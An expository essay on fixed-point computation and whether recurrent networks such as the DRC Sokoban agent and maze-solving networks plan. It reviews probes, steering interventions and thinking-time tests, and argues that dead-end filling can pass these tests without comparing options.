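# Fixed-point computation and the tests for planning in recurrent networks

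## Planning, fixed points and the comparison of options

A recurrent neural network applies the same computation repeatedly to its internal state. Some of these networks solve mazes and puzzles well enough that researchers have asked whether they plan, that is, whether they work out the consequences of their actions before acting. The case for planning usually rests on four observations: the network does better when it runs for longer, it can handle larger problems than those it was trained on, a simple classifier can decode a plan from its activations, and changing that plan changes what the network does.

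A network can produce the same observations through a different process, settling step by step on a single answer without ever comparing two candidates. Whether such a network plans depends partly on how settling works and partly on what "planning" means.

### Planning at decision time

Planning has a fairly technical sense in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word to mean building imagined future trajectories from a model of the world. An agent does background planning when it uses its model to improve its policy (its rule for choosing actions), and decision-time planning when it uses its model to pick its next action.

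An agent can benefit from planning during training without planning when it acts, as Hamrick and colleagues' experiments with DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero show. One variant of MuZero searched through imagined futures only when computing its learning targets, and acted directly from the trained policy. Its median score across eight tasks was 68.5%, on a scale where a randomly initialised policy scores 0 and the full program 100. A variant that looked only one step ahead scored 46.7%. So a good deal of the first variant's skill came from planning during training, even though it did not plan when it acted. A skilled policy is therefore poor evidence of planning at decision time, which is the only kind at issue in the debate over recurrent networks.

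The full program does search when it acts. Each simulation starts from the present state and follows promising actions through the learned model until it reaches one it has not yet tried. The program adds the predicted result to a tree, estimates the rewards to come, and passes that estimate back up to the first move. After a set number of simulations (25 in the puzzle game Sokoban, 150 in Go on a 9x9 board), the program has an estimated return for each first move it explored and a count of how often the search went through that move. It then picks its move at random, with probabilities that depend on the counts. This fits *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes a decision-time planner as evaluating potential outcomes and then selecting the most promising action or sequence of actions.

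A network with no explicit model of the world cannot meet a definition that demands one. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, who studied an agent trained on Sokoban, therefore loosened the definition. A plan, for them, is a sequence of potential future actions, and an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. it forms plans;
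2. it evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences;
3. the plans influence it when it acts.

How the agent makes its predictions does not matter. Bush and colleagues argue that this is close to older usage. In classical AI, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They cite the neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel, who define planning as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

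The condition about evaluation is the hardest to test. A classifier can show fairly directly that a plan is present, and an intervention can show that it affects behaviour, but evaluation has no equally obvious sign. Bush and colleagues accept avoiding or improving bad plans as evidence of evaluation. The model-based definition from which they started has the agent select the actions with the *best* predicted consequences, which implies a comparison between options, but the three conditions do not include the word "best". An agent that made one plan, predicted that it would fail, and repaired it would arguably satisfy all three without having scored a second plan.

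### Fixed points and how fast a computation reaches them

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, give a one-line example of a computation that settles:

x(t+1) = (x(t) + 1)/2

Here x(t) is a single number, the state after t iterations, or applications of the rule. Starting from x(0) = 0, the rule produces 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1. The rule maps 1 to itself, so 1 is a fixed point, meaning a state that the update rule leaves unchanged.

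This simple rule has some of the properties that people look for in a planner. Its answer improves with time, since every iteration halves the error. If it is stopped early, the current state serves as a provisional answer. Overwriting the state with 0.2 makes the next readings 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, so the stored number affects what follows. But the rule does not compare options. It averages the current state and 1, but neither is a candidate with a score attached, and the rule does not check that 0.75 is a better answer than 0.5 before moving to it.

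Extra iterations do not improve the output of every update rule. Anil and colleagues give the example of x(t+1) = x(t) + 1, which never settles on a value, so its output depends on where it started and how long it ran. They also mention weather simulations, where a longer run predicts the weather for a later day but does not improve the forecast for the original day.

For networks the usual letters are z for the internal state and x for the input, meaning the problem to solve. With f as the update rule, a fixed point satisfies

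z* = f(z*, x)

Networks of this kind generally use weight tying and input injection. Weight tying means that the network uses the same parameters at every iteration, so a user can run it for longer than it ran in training. Input injection means that the network receives the problem again at every iteration. The halving rule shows why input injection matters. If an input x replaces the 1, the rule becomes z(t+1) = (z(t) + x)/2, which settles at x. If x is supplied only once, as the starting state, the rule becomes z(t+1) = z(t)/2, which approaches 0 for every problem. Anil and colleagues make the general point about path independence, their term for reaching the same long-run behaviour on a given input from any starting state. Without input injection, the long-run behaviour of a path-independent network cannot depend on its input.

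The residual, ||f(z, x) - z||, is the size of the change that one more iteration would make. It is zero at a fixed point. In practice, people stop the iteration after a set number of steps or once the residual falls below a threshold.

Settling is guaranteed if the rule is a contraction, which means that one application brings any two states closer together by at least a constant factor. For some λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1, and for all states u and v,

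||f(u, x) - f(v, x)|| ≤ λ ||u - v||

The halving rule has λ = 1/2. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point, and that repeated application leads there from every starting state. *Economic Networks* (2022) gives the version for closed subsets of ordinary n-dimensional space, along with the error bound

||z(n) - z*|| ≤ λⁿ ||z(0) - z*||

In words, after n iterations the remaining error is at most λⁿ times the error at the start.

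The proof is short. Each step is at most λ times as long as the one before, so the remaining distance shrinks geometrically and the states converge to a limit. That limit is a fixed point because a contraction is continuous. There cannot be two fixed points, since the rule would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place. The space must be complete so that it contains the limit. *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) gives the example of the map (1 - x²)/2 on the rational numbers between 0.3 and 0.6. This map is a contraction but has no fixed point in that space, because the only candidate, √2 - 1, is irrational.

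Banach's bound is hard to use in practice because it depends on the distance to z*, which is unknown until z* is found. Some versions avoid this problem, including one in *Cauchy's Equations and Ulam's Problem* (2014) that bounds the error by the residual divided by (1 - λ). For the halving rule at 0.875, the next step would be 0.0625, so the bound is 0.0625/0.5 = 0.125, which is exactly the distance left. A small residual doesn't guarantee a small error, since the error may be a hundred times the residual if λ is 0.99.

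The other version needs only λ and the length of the first step. As *Existence and uniqueness of solutions of linear sparse matrix equations* (2015) sets out,

||z(n) - z*|| ≤ λⁿ/(1 - λ) · ||z(1) - z(0)||

so one can work out in advance how many iterations will be enough. Starting from 0, the halving rule needs ten iterations to come within 0.001 of its limit. The rule x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1 has the same limit and needs 66. A slower problem rewards more computation, then, and it does so although neither rule compares anything.

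Most trained networks lack this guarantee. Anil and colleagues note that a network's update is a contraction when the singular values of its Jacobian (the matrix describing how each part of the next state responds to each part of the current one) are all below 1. Strictly, they must stay below 1 by some fixed margin. The networks in their experiments do not enforce this. Such a network may have several fixed points, fall into a repeating cycle, or diverge. Some fixed points also do not draw nearby states towards them. For example, squaring leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged, but repeatedly squaring 0.99 moves it away from 1 and towards 0. An attractor is a fixed point or repeating cycle that nearby states move towards.

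### Comparing options in an eight-cell maze

An option is an action, route or answer that a system could adopt. A system compares options when it computes an evaluation for each of at least two options, and the relation between the evaluations determines which option it adopts.

This definition excludes some similar cases. A system that checks one route against a fixed standard, and takes the route if it passes, has evaluated only one option. A system that scores two routes and then takes whichever it found first has evaluated both, but the scores don't affect its choice. A stopping rule doesn't qualify either, because comparing the residual with a threshold determines when the system answers, not what it answers. The definition is operational because it makes a prediction that can be tested. If the two evaluations are swapped and nothing else is changed, the choice should switch. MuZero's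 search meets the definition with one small qualification. The program draws its move at random from weighted odds, so the evaluations determine the odds but not always the move itself.

A small maze makes the definition easier to apply. It has eight cells, with S as the start and G as the goal:

```
S - a - x - b - G
    |
    c - d - f
```

The lines are open links. There is one route from S to G, along the top, and it takes 4 moves. The corridor c-d-f leads nowhere. Opening a link between f and b changes that:

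```
S - a - x - b - G
    |       |
    c - d - f
```

Now there is a second route, S-a-c-d-f-b-G, which takes 6 moves. Neither version has a link between x and d; such a link would create another loop and give even the first maze two routes. (The cells x and f have nothing to do with the input x and the update rule f.)

In the maze with f-b closed, only one complete route exists, so a solver can find it without choosing between routes. With f-b open there are two, and a solver must take x rather than c at the junction a to follow the shorter one. Taking the shorter route is still little evidence that the solver compared the two, because the rule "keep going straight ahead where you can" also takes x at the junction and reaches G in 4 moves without evaluating anything.

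A system can meet the definition of comparison using only local updates. Suppose every cell stores an estimate of its distance to G and keeps resetting it to one more than the smallest estimate among its neighbours. G stays at 0 and the other cells start with very large numbers. In the maze with f-b open, the estimates settle at 2 for x and 4 for c. The cell a uses the smaller, so a solver standing at a moves to x. The system compares the options at a without representing a whole route anywhere. People often picture comparison as tree search, in which the solver writes out S-a-x-b-G and S-a-c-d-f-b-G in full, counts 4 and 6 steps, and takes the shorter route, but the definition requires much less than that.

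A comparison can also run in parallel. In a winner-take-all circuit, one unit might stand for "go to x" and another for "go to c", each driven by how good its move is, and the two suppress each other until only the stronger remains active. The comparison can also be spread over time. A solver might measure the upper route, store its length, 4, measure the lower route many iterations later, and keep whichever is shorter. Someone looking at any single iteration of that solver would see only one route.

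In the example with stored distances, the update compares options at every junction, and the numbers eventually stop changing, which makes the final set a fixed point. A network can therefore compare options while settling on a fixed point. To find out whether a particular network does so, one has to look at what its update does with the alternatives.

### What a counterexample can establish

The argument against the tests for planning takes the form of a counterexample. Take some system N and some test T.

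1. N passes T.
2. N makes no comparison of options.
3. So passing T does not establish that a system compares options.
4. Planning requires a comparison of options.
5. So N does not plan, and passing T does not establish planning.

Inferring 3 from 1 and 2 doesn't require a view about what planning is, but concluding 5 does, because 5 depends on 4. Someone who rejects 4 can accept everything up to 3 and reply that N is an unfamiliar kind of planner, which the test correctly identified. Premise 4 is disputed. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, describes a theory by Kris Jensen and colleagues in which the brain plans by filling in the gaps between the present and a goal.

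A sound counterexample shows that passing T does not guarantee that a system compares options, but passing could still make comparison more likely. How much more depends on the probability that a system which compares options passes T, divided by the probability that a system which does not compare them passes T. A pass is substantial evidence of comparison if this ratio is 10, and almost no evidence if it is close to 1. One odd system that passes without comparing options barely lowers the ratio, but a whole family of such systems that ordinary training readily produces could lower it a lot.

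Even if one system passes the test of extra computation and another passes the test of a readable plan, both without comparing options, a defender can still say that only a system that compares options would pass all the tests. To answer that, a critic needs a single system that passes every test without comparing options.

Finally, the choice of N involves a trade-off. Premise 2 is easy to establish for a hand-written rule, because anyone can read the rule and see that it scores no alternatives. The halving rule is the extreme case, but it has no actions to choose, so it could hardly count as a planner. Even with a hand-written maze solver, it is uncertain whether training would ever produce such a rule. Using a trained network removes that uncertainty, but the critic then has to show that no comparison occurs anywhere among its activations, including comparisons that are local, parallel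 or spread over time.

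## The tests used to attribute planning to recurrent networks

Researchers developed the main tests for planning on one kind of network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), mostly while it played Sokoban. The tests address different reasons to doubt that the agent plans. It might have memorised what to do, or it might follow a shallow rule of thumb. The plan that researchers read from its activations might be a by-product that doesn't affect its moves. Or the agent might be a step-by-step solver, which builds and repairs one answer over many iterations without ever scoring an alternative. The tests are fairly good at ruling out memorisation, rules of thumb and by-products, but much worse at ruling out a step-by-step solver.

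### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there. One wrong push can therefore make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8x8 playing area.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the agent and released levels in three grades. The "unfiltered" levels came straight from a random generator. For the medium grade they kept only levels that a small trained network had failed ten times, and for the hard grade they filtered with a stronger network.

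A ConvLSTM is a recurrent network whose memory has the layout of a grid, with a short list of numbers for each square of the board. At each iteration it updates a square's numbers from those of the square itself and its immediate neighbours. The DRC stacks several such layers and runs the whole stack several times before every move. The version that researchers have studied most, DRC(3,3), has three layers and three iterations per move. If i(t) is the encoded picture of the board at move t, and s(t-1) is the state left over from the previous move, the new state is

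s(t) = f(f(f(s(t-1), i(t)), i(t)), i(t))

The agent therefore has both weight tying, since f is the same each time, and input injection, since i(t) enters at every iteration. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, so some information can cross the grid faster than one square at a time. A final network converts the state into a probability for each move and an estimate of the total reward to come. That estimate is a single number for the agent's current position rather than one for each move.

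Training rewards the agent for finishing a level and for each box on a target, and penalizes it slightly for every step. The agent receives no model of the game, and no component is designed to simulate future moves. Reinforcement learning researchers call such an agent model-free.

### Unfamiliar levels and small training sets

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, looking for three properties in the agent's behaviour: generalising across a vast number of situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra time. They argued that definitions requiring explicit look-ahead emphasise the mechanism over the foresight it produces, and would rule out a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

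Success at the game is weak evidence of planning. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels. A ResNet, an ordinary deep network with no recurrence, solved 96%. An agent that simulates possible futures with an explicit model solved 84%, and a network whose structure imitates a classical planning algorithm solved 56%.

The experiments on data efficiency are more informative. Guez and colleagues trained agents on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels and tested them on new ones. With 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one iteration per move, the gap was 33.5 points. When the number of boxes was raised to seven, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3), 18.5% for DRC(1,1) and 34% for the agent with the explicit model.

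These results rule out the crudest kind of reflex, a memorised table of boards and moves, which would have no entry for a seven-box level, but they do not rule out a step-by-step solver. A rule that extends a path from a box to a target works the same way for the seventh box as for the fourth, and a convolutional network applies the same weights at every square, which makes it easy for the rule to transfer to levels with more boxes.

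In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested generalisation further by replacing the agent's final network, which accepts only one board size, with simple readouts from each square, so that the recurrent part could run on boards of any size. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were longer than ten squares in both directions. They also built long zig-zag levels, which the agent solved up to 15x15 but failed from 16x16 onwards, however much time it had. These levels involve little choice of route, so the limit there seems to be how far the network can extend a plan, not how many options it can compare.

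### When and why thinking time helps

Guez and colleagues tested whether the agent benefits from extra time by holding it still for up to ten "thinking steps" at the start of a level. The board does not change during these steps, but the network keeps running, at three iterations per step for DRC(3,3). The DRC networks improved by about 5% on medium levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve, so repeated computation alone is not enough to produce the gain. Taufeeque and colleagues replicated the test and report a gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps, with a slight drop beyond 16.

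Passing this test is evidence against a shallow heuristic, because a fixed rule that maps the board to a move gives the same move whether it is applied once or ten times. But any computation that approaches its answer gradually will also improve with more steps, as the halving rule did without any options to compare.

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked at levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. Without the thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one such level it moved a box aside and then pushed another towards its target, which blocked the way for a third. With thinking time it placed the boxes in an order that worked. Thinking time therefore helps largely by preventing a greedy early push that the agent cannot undo.

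The agent also finds time for itself. At the start of a level it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step costs reward. Several results suggest that this pacing is useful:

- Six forced thinking steps eliminate about 75% of the early cycles.
- When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
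- On hard levels the decoded plan is worse than usual when a cycle begins, and it improves faster during a cycle than at comparable moments outside one.
- Agents that could stand still more cheaply than they could walk did more standing and less pacing, while the total time spent in cycles stayed roughly constant.

Training has evidently produced an agent that waits until its plan is better developed. But the agent could do this without comparing plans, by following something like a stopping rule based on the residual and holding off while its state is still changing quickly.

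If the agent used its time to work through alternatives one after another, it should take longer on levels with more alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this using A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of reachable positions and always expands the one with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The number of positions A\* expands roughly measures how much searching a level requires, and it had little relation to the number of thinking steps the agent needed. However, the best solution tended to be longer for levels that the agent solved only after more thinking.

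A step-by-step solver would be expected to take time that grows with the length of the solution, not with the amount of searching. So would a network that compares options in parallel, like the maze solver in which every cell stores its distance to the goal. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might also be searching with a different heuristic, since A\* would expand fewer positions with a better estimate of the remaining moves. The result is evidence mainly against a serial search that resembles A\*.

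Bush and colleagues measured the effect of length more directly. They built levels with a box and a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. The obvious first move, pushing the near box onto its target, seals the corridor. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively to solve at least half of the levels. In the decoded plans, a path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's plan for the near box changes when the path reaches the mouth, which explains why longer corridors need more steps.

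Bush and colleagues take this as evidence of search, and it does show that distant parts of the board affect the first move. But a solver could produce the same pattern by growing one path and changing whatever conflicts with it, without scoring a second candidate.

### Reading a plan from the activations

To find out what the agent represents, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two quantities for every square. The agent approach direction is the direction in which the agent will move when it next steps onto the square. The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each quantity is either one of four directions or NEVER, which means the event does not happen again in the episode. The labels come from what the agent later does.

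The probes were deliberately weak. The smallest had 160 parameters and read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a single square. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. Most squares have the label NEVER, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always predicting NEVER. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. It balances missed cases against false alarms within each label, then gives every label equal weight.

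As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board. Averaging their results over the five labels gives about 0.93 for box pushes at the second layer, against 0.25 for the baseline. For the agent's own movements, the third layer gives 0.85, against 0.23. A baseline given only one square is bound to do badly, since the square's contents reveal little about the routes that will cross it. With a 3x3 patch as input, the baseline for box pushes rises to 0.52, while the second-layer probe gains only about 0.01. So the network holds the information at the square itself, and the probe is not working it out from the board.

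The directions decoded across the whole board usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Using a similar probe on hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A network that chose each move by reflex, without regard to later ones, would not contain this information about future moves.

Probes can also read a plan from a network that is not recurrent. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on the ResNet, which starts its computation afresh at every move. The probe reached an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for the DRC. The ResNet forms its plan layer by layer within a single pass. To connect a plan with extra computation, researchers have to track how the plan changes over time.

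Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 iterations, in 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after each iteration. The probe score rose over the 15 iterations at all three layers. They describe the rise as an improvement in the plan, which is probably right, since the agent also solves more levels when given thinking time. But the score measures agreement with the agent's later behaviour, so it would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad plan that it then carried out. The halving rule behaves the same way, since 0.875 is a better prediction of its final value than 0.5. A rising score rules out a plan fixed at the first iteration, but any process that converges on one plan will produce a rising score.

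### Steering the agent onto a longer route

A probe can read information that the network never uses. To test for this, Bush and colleagues changed the activations and checked whether the agent's route changed.

The test used two sets of 200 levels, and each set consisted of 25 designs in eight orientations. In one set the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and in the other it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. The intervention used the probe's weights, which include a vector of 32 numbers for each label. Adding a label's vector to the activations at a square pushes them towards that label.

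To block the short route, Bush and colleagues added the vector for NEVER to its squares at every step of the episode. They also added a vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route at each step until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over five sets of vectors.

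| Route and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The probe vectors did better at every layer, so the agent uses the decoded plan. The random vectors still did surprisingly well in places. For the agent's route, their standard deviations were 33 to 38 percentage points, so some worked far more often than others. Perhaps disturbing the squares of the short route is sometimes enough to divert the agent.

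The permanent block also limits what the test can show about options. If cell x is kept closed in the eight-cell maze with the link f-b open, the only route left is S-a-c-d-f-b-G, and even a solver that cannot compare two routes will take it. The NEVER vector does not put up a wall, and the agent still sees an open square. But if the network treats NEVER as a closed square, the intervention removes an option and leaves the agent nothing to choose between.

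When Bush and colleagues left out the block and added only the directions, steering became less successful, and the drop was much larger for the agent's route than for the box's. They suggest that the agent finds its own path largely by avoiding squares marked NEVER, and that it plans box routes somewhat differently.

In another set of 200 levels, which also had a corridor that a greedy push would seal, the agent solved none without thinking time. Adding the right direction at one or two squares let it solve many of them. This is useful evidence because a crude disturbance would be more likely to harm the agent's play than improve it.

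Taufeeque and colleagues tried steering on ordinary hard levels instead of purpose-built ones. Changing the decoded direction of a box changed the agent's action to match in 49.3% of cases. The agent tended to resist changes that would jam a box against a wall. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted cases where any of the three alternative directions worked without such a jam. For the agent's own direction, the two rates were 7.1% and 20.7%, so the very high rates for agent routes in the purpose-built levels do not carry over to harder ones.

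The network's resistance to jamming a box suggests that it checks some consequences of a push. But checking one push against a fixed standard is not comparing options, which requires at least two evaluations. The steering experiments change the plan directly and don't alter an evaluation. The test that follows from the definition would swap the scores of two plans and see whether the choice switched.

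### Plans and thinking time during training

If thinking steps help the agent by improving its decoded plan, the plan and the benefit should appear together as the agent learns. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it could solve only with five thinking steps. This number correlated strongly with how well the probes could read the plan. The agent began to benefit reliably from thinking time only once the probes could read its plan well. Copies whose plans improved more during the thinking steps also gained more levels.

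This makes it less likely that the plan and the benefit from extra time come from unrelated mechanisms. The correlation is weaker evidence than the steering, since many abilities improve early in training and would correlate with one another. The correlation also weakens later in training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent for two billion steps and found that most of the benefit from thinking time had appeared within the first 70 million. On medium levels, the benefit slowly declined after about 200 million steps, while the agent's overall success continued to rise. They speculate that the agent had become better at deciding for itself when to stop and think. In any case, a step-by-step solver would also acquire its plan and its use for extra iterations together, because it uses the iterations to build the plan.

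### Evidence that the agent evaluates its plans

The evidence for evaluation, the second of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning, consists mainly of examples in which the decoded plan changes before the agent carries it out. In one, the plan at first takes a box down a short corridor, which the box would block, cutting the agent off from another box. Over the next few iterations, the plan switches to a longer route. In other examples, the plan first sends two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them, in some cases the one that could go elsewhere.

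Bush and colleagues present these examples as qualitative evidence and say only that the agent appears to evaluate. They designed the levels to make the plans easy to see, and the examples do not show how often such revisions occur or fail. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes onto one target.

A revised plan also has two possible explanations. The network may score the old plan and a new one and adopt the better, or it may detect a fault in its only plan and repair it. Bush and colleagues changed the walls during some episodes, and the results help a little to tell these explanations apart. In five examples, a new wall blocked the planned route, and the agent found another route every time. In five more, they removed a wall, which opened a shorter route while the existing one still worked. The agent switched to the shorter route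 in three of these and kept to the longer one in the other two.

A solver that only repairs faults would keep a route that works, so the two failures fit repair better than comparison. The three successes show that the agent can sometimes move to a better route when nothing is wrong with the old one, although the result would look the same if a new path happened to grow faster through the opening. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent marks some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives to them. Ten chosen examples cannot settle whether the agent compares routes, but removing walls tests comparison better than adding them, and the test would be easy to run on hundreds of levels.

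Taufeeque and colleagues looked inside their DRC for evidence of search, which they define as producing more than one candidate plan, finished or not, predicting how each would turn out, and adopting the one rated highest. The network did sometimes revise a plan, but they found no sign that it held several plans at once, and no mechanism for deciding between them. They also trained probes to predict the agent's estimate of future reward from the activations at single squares. The probes explained between 41% and 79% of the variation in that estimate, depending on the layer, but a visual check revealed no pattern of separate values for separate plans. They conclude, with what they call low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense. Failing to find separate values with a probe is weak evidence that the network doesn't compute them, and a firmer answer requires tracing the circuit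 that produces the plan.

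## Maze networks that solve by filling dead ends

Recurrent networks that solve mazes are simpler than the Sokoban agent, and researchers understand fairly well how at least one of them works. Its method closely resembles, but does not exactly match, dead-end filling, in which a solver closes off blind alleys until only the route is left, without comparing routes. The network improves with extra iterations, solves mazes far larger than any in its training data, and outputs its current answer at every iteration. This makes it the clearest trained counterexample to the tests for planning.

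### Learning to solve mazes from pictures

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduced the maze task. The network receives a picture of a maze with black walls, white passages and a coloured square at each end of the route. It must return a picture of the same size in which the route is white and everything else is black. An answer counts as correct only if every square is right. The walls and openings between cells also take up squares, so a 9x9 picture contains only 25 cells.

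A program generates each maze by starting with walls between all the cells and wandering through the grid. It opens a wall whenever it moves to an unvisited cell, and backtracks when the current cell has no unvisited neighbors. It never opens a wall between two cells it has already visited, so the maze has no loops and exactly one route between any two cells. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, supplied the correct answers, but any path-finding method would have given the same ones because there is only one route.

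In these early experiments, a recurrent network did about as well as an ordinary network with the same number of layers. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) found an advantage for recurrence in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* when they ran networks for more iterations than in training. They trained the networks on 50,000 mazes of 9x9 squares and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13x13. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and five more iterations at test time could raise this to over 70%.

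These networks had weight tying but no input injection, so they received the maze only once, at the start. Their answers could get worse if they ran for too long. In one example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, the output after four iterations showed two routes leaving the red square. Over the next few iterations, one route grew brighter and the other faded, until the answer was correct at the seventh. By the ninth, a few squares had flipped to the wrong colour.

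The maze had only one complete route, so the other branch must have been a dead end. A solver that fills dead ends could produce much the same sequence of pictures as one that considers two routes and chooses one.

### Input injection and progressive loss

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) stopped the answers from deteriorating by adding input injection, which they call recall, and a new training method, which they call progressive loss.

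With progressive loss, the network first runs for a random number of iterations, n, without learning anything from them. Training then treats the resulting state as a fresh starting point, and rewards the network for producing the right answer after a further k iterations, where k is also random. In the maze experiments n + k was at most 30. The network therefore practises improving partly finished answers, and it cannot rely on doing one particular thing at, say, the fifth iteration. Bansal and colleagues combined this with the ordinary loss L(full), which measures the error after a complete run:

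L = (1 - α) L(full) + α L(progressive)

For the maze networks, the best value of α was only 0.01. After training on 9x9 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97% of 59x59 mazes on average. Networks with input injection alone solved 83%, and networks without input injection solved none. About one in five networks with input injection never reached 99% accuracy on the training mazes, and Bansal and colleagues left these out of the averages.

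The network also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201x201 squares. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong square. Mazes of this size took about 2,000 iterations.

### Recovery from a disturbed state

A network that settles on its answer should return to that answer after a disturbance. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 13x13 mazes in three ways. They added random noise to the state after the first iteration, replaced the state with zeros, or swapped in the state from a different maze after 50 iterations. The table gives the average number of iterations to a solution, with the best accuracy in brackets.

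| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | Another maze's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 27.7 (87%) | none (0%) | none (0%) | none (0%) |
| Progressive loss only | 16.9 (95%) | none (0%) | none (0%) | none (0%) |
| Input injection only | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Both changes | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

The failures without input injection are unsurprising, because those networks have no record of the maze once the state is gone. With both changes, the network recovers every time and needs only a few extra iterations. In another test, Bansal and colleagues moved the end of the route two steps closer to the start after the network had solved the maze, and it corrected its answer almost at once.

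Bansal and colleagues describe the swap as a test of whether the network continually compares its solution with the problem. The results are consistent with that, but checking an answer against the maze is different from comparing two answers. The halving rule from the first section also returns to 1 after someone replaces its current number with any other, even though it has no options to compare. Recovery shows that the state moves towards an attractor that depends on the input, but not which computation moves it there.

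### Dead-end filling in the eight-cell maze

Dead-end filling repeatedly closes every cell, other than the start and goal, that has only one open neighbour. It stops when no such cell remains. Here again is the eight-cell maze with the link f-b closed:

```
S - a - x - b - G
    |
    c - d - f
```

On the first sweep, f has only one open neighbour, d, so the filler closes f. This leaves c as d's only open neighbour, so the second sweep closes d. The third closes c. The cell a still has S and x as open neighbours, and x and b also have two each, so a fourth sweep changes nothing. The open cells are now S, a, x, b and G, which form the route.

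With f-b open, the filler closes nothing:

```
S - a - x - b - G
    |       |
    c - d - f
```

Every cell other than S and G already has at least two open neighbours, so this maze is a fixed point and more sweeps won't change it. Both routes stay open, and the filler cannot select the 4-move route over the 6-move one.

If an experimenter marks x as filled, the cells a, b, c, d and f each still have two open neighbours, so the filler again closes nothing, and the only route left is S-a-c-d-f-b-G. If the experimenter marks c instead, the first sweep closes d, the second closes f, and the short route remains. The filler cannot select a route itself, but the experimenter can steer it onto either one, much as Bush and colleagues steered the Sokoban agent onto a longer route. This works only when there is another route to take. If the experimenter marks x while f-b is closed, no complete route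 is left, and after four sweeps only S and G remain open.

The filler does equally well on the other tests:

- **Extra computation.** In the maze with f-b closed, the number of wrongly open cells falls from 3 to 2, 1 and 0. Each sweep improves the provisional answer, and a blind corridor of 50 cells would need 50 sweeps.
- **Larger problems.** The rule mentions only a cell and its neighbours, so it works in a loop-free maze of any size.
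- **A readable plan.** The list of open cells is the plan, and a probe could read it from a single number per cell. Its accuracy would rise with every sweep.

The filler checks each branch against a fixed standard and keeps every branch that passes, even if that means keeping two or none. At junction a, it closes c because the corridor behind it leads nowhere. A defender of the tests could object that closing c and leaving x open is a way of comparing them, but c would close in the same way whatever happened to x. Elimination leaves a single route in the loop-free maze only because the maze contained a single route.

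The algorithm therefore passes the tests without comparing options.

### Evidence that a trained network fills dead ends

A researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, trained Bansal and colleagues' network on 9x9 mazes, ran it on a 33x33 maze, and plotted its output over 40 iterations to try to find out what the network does. The work dates from February 2023 and is described in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*.

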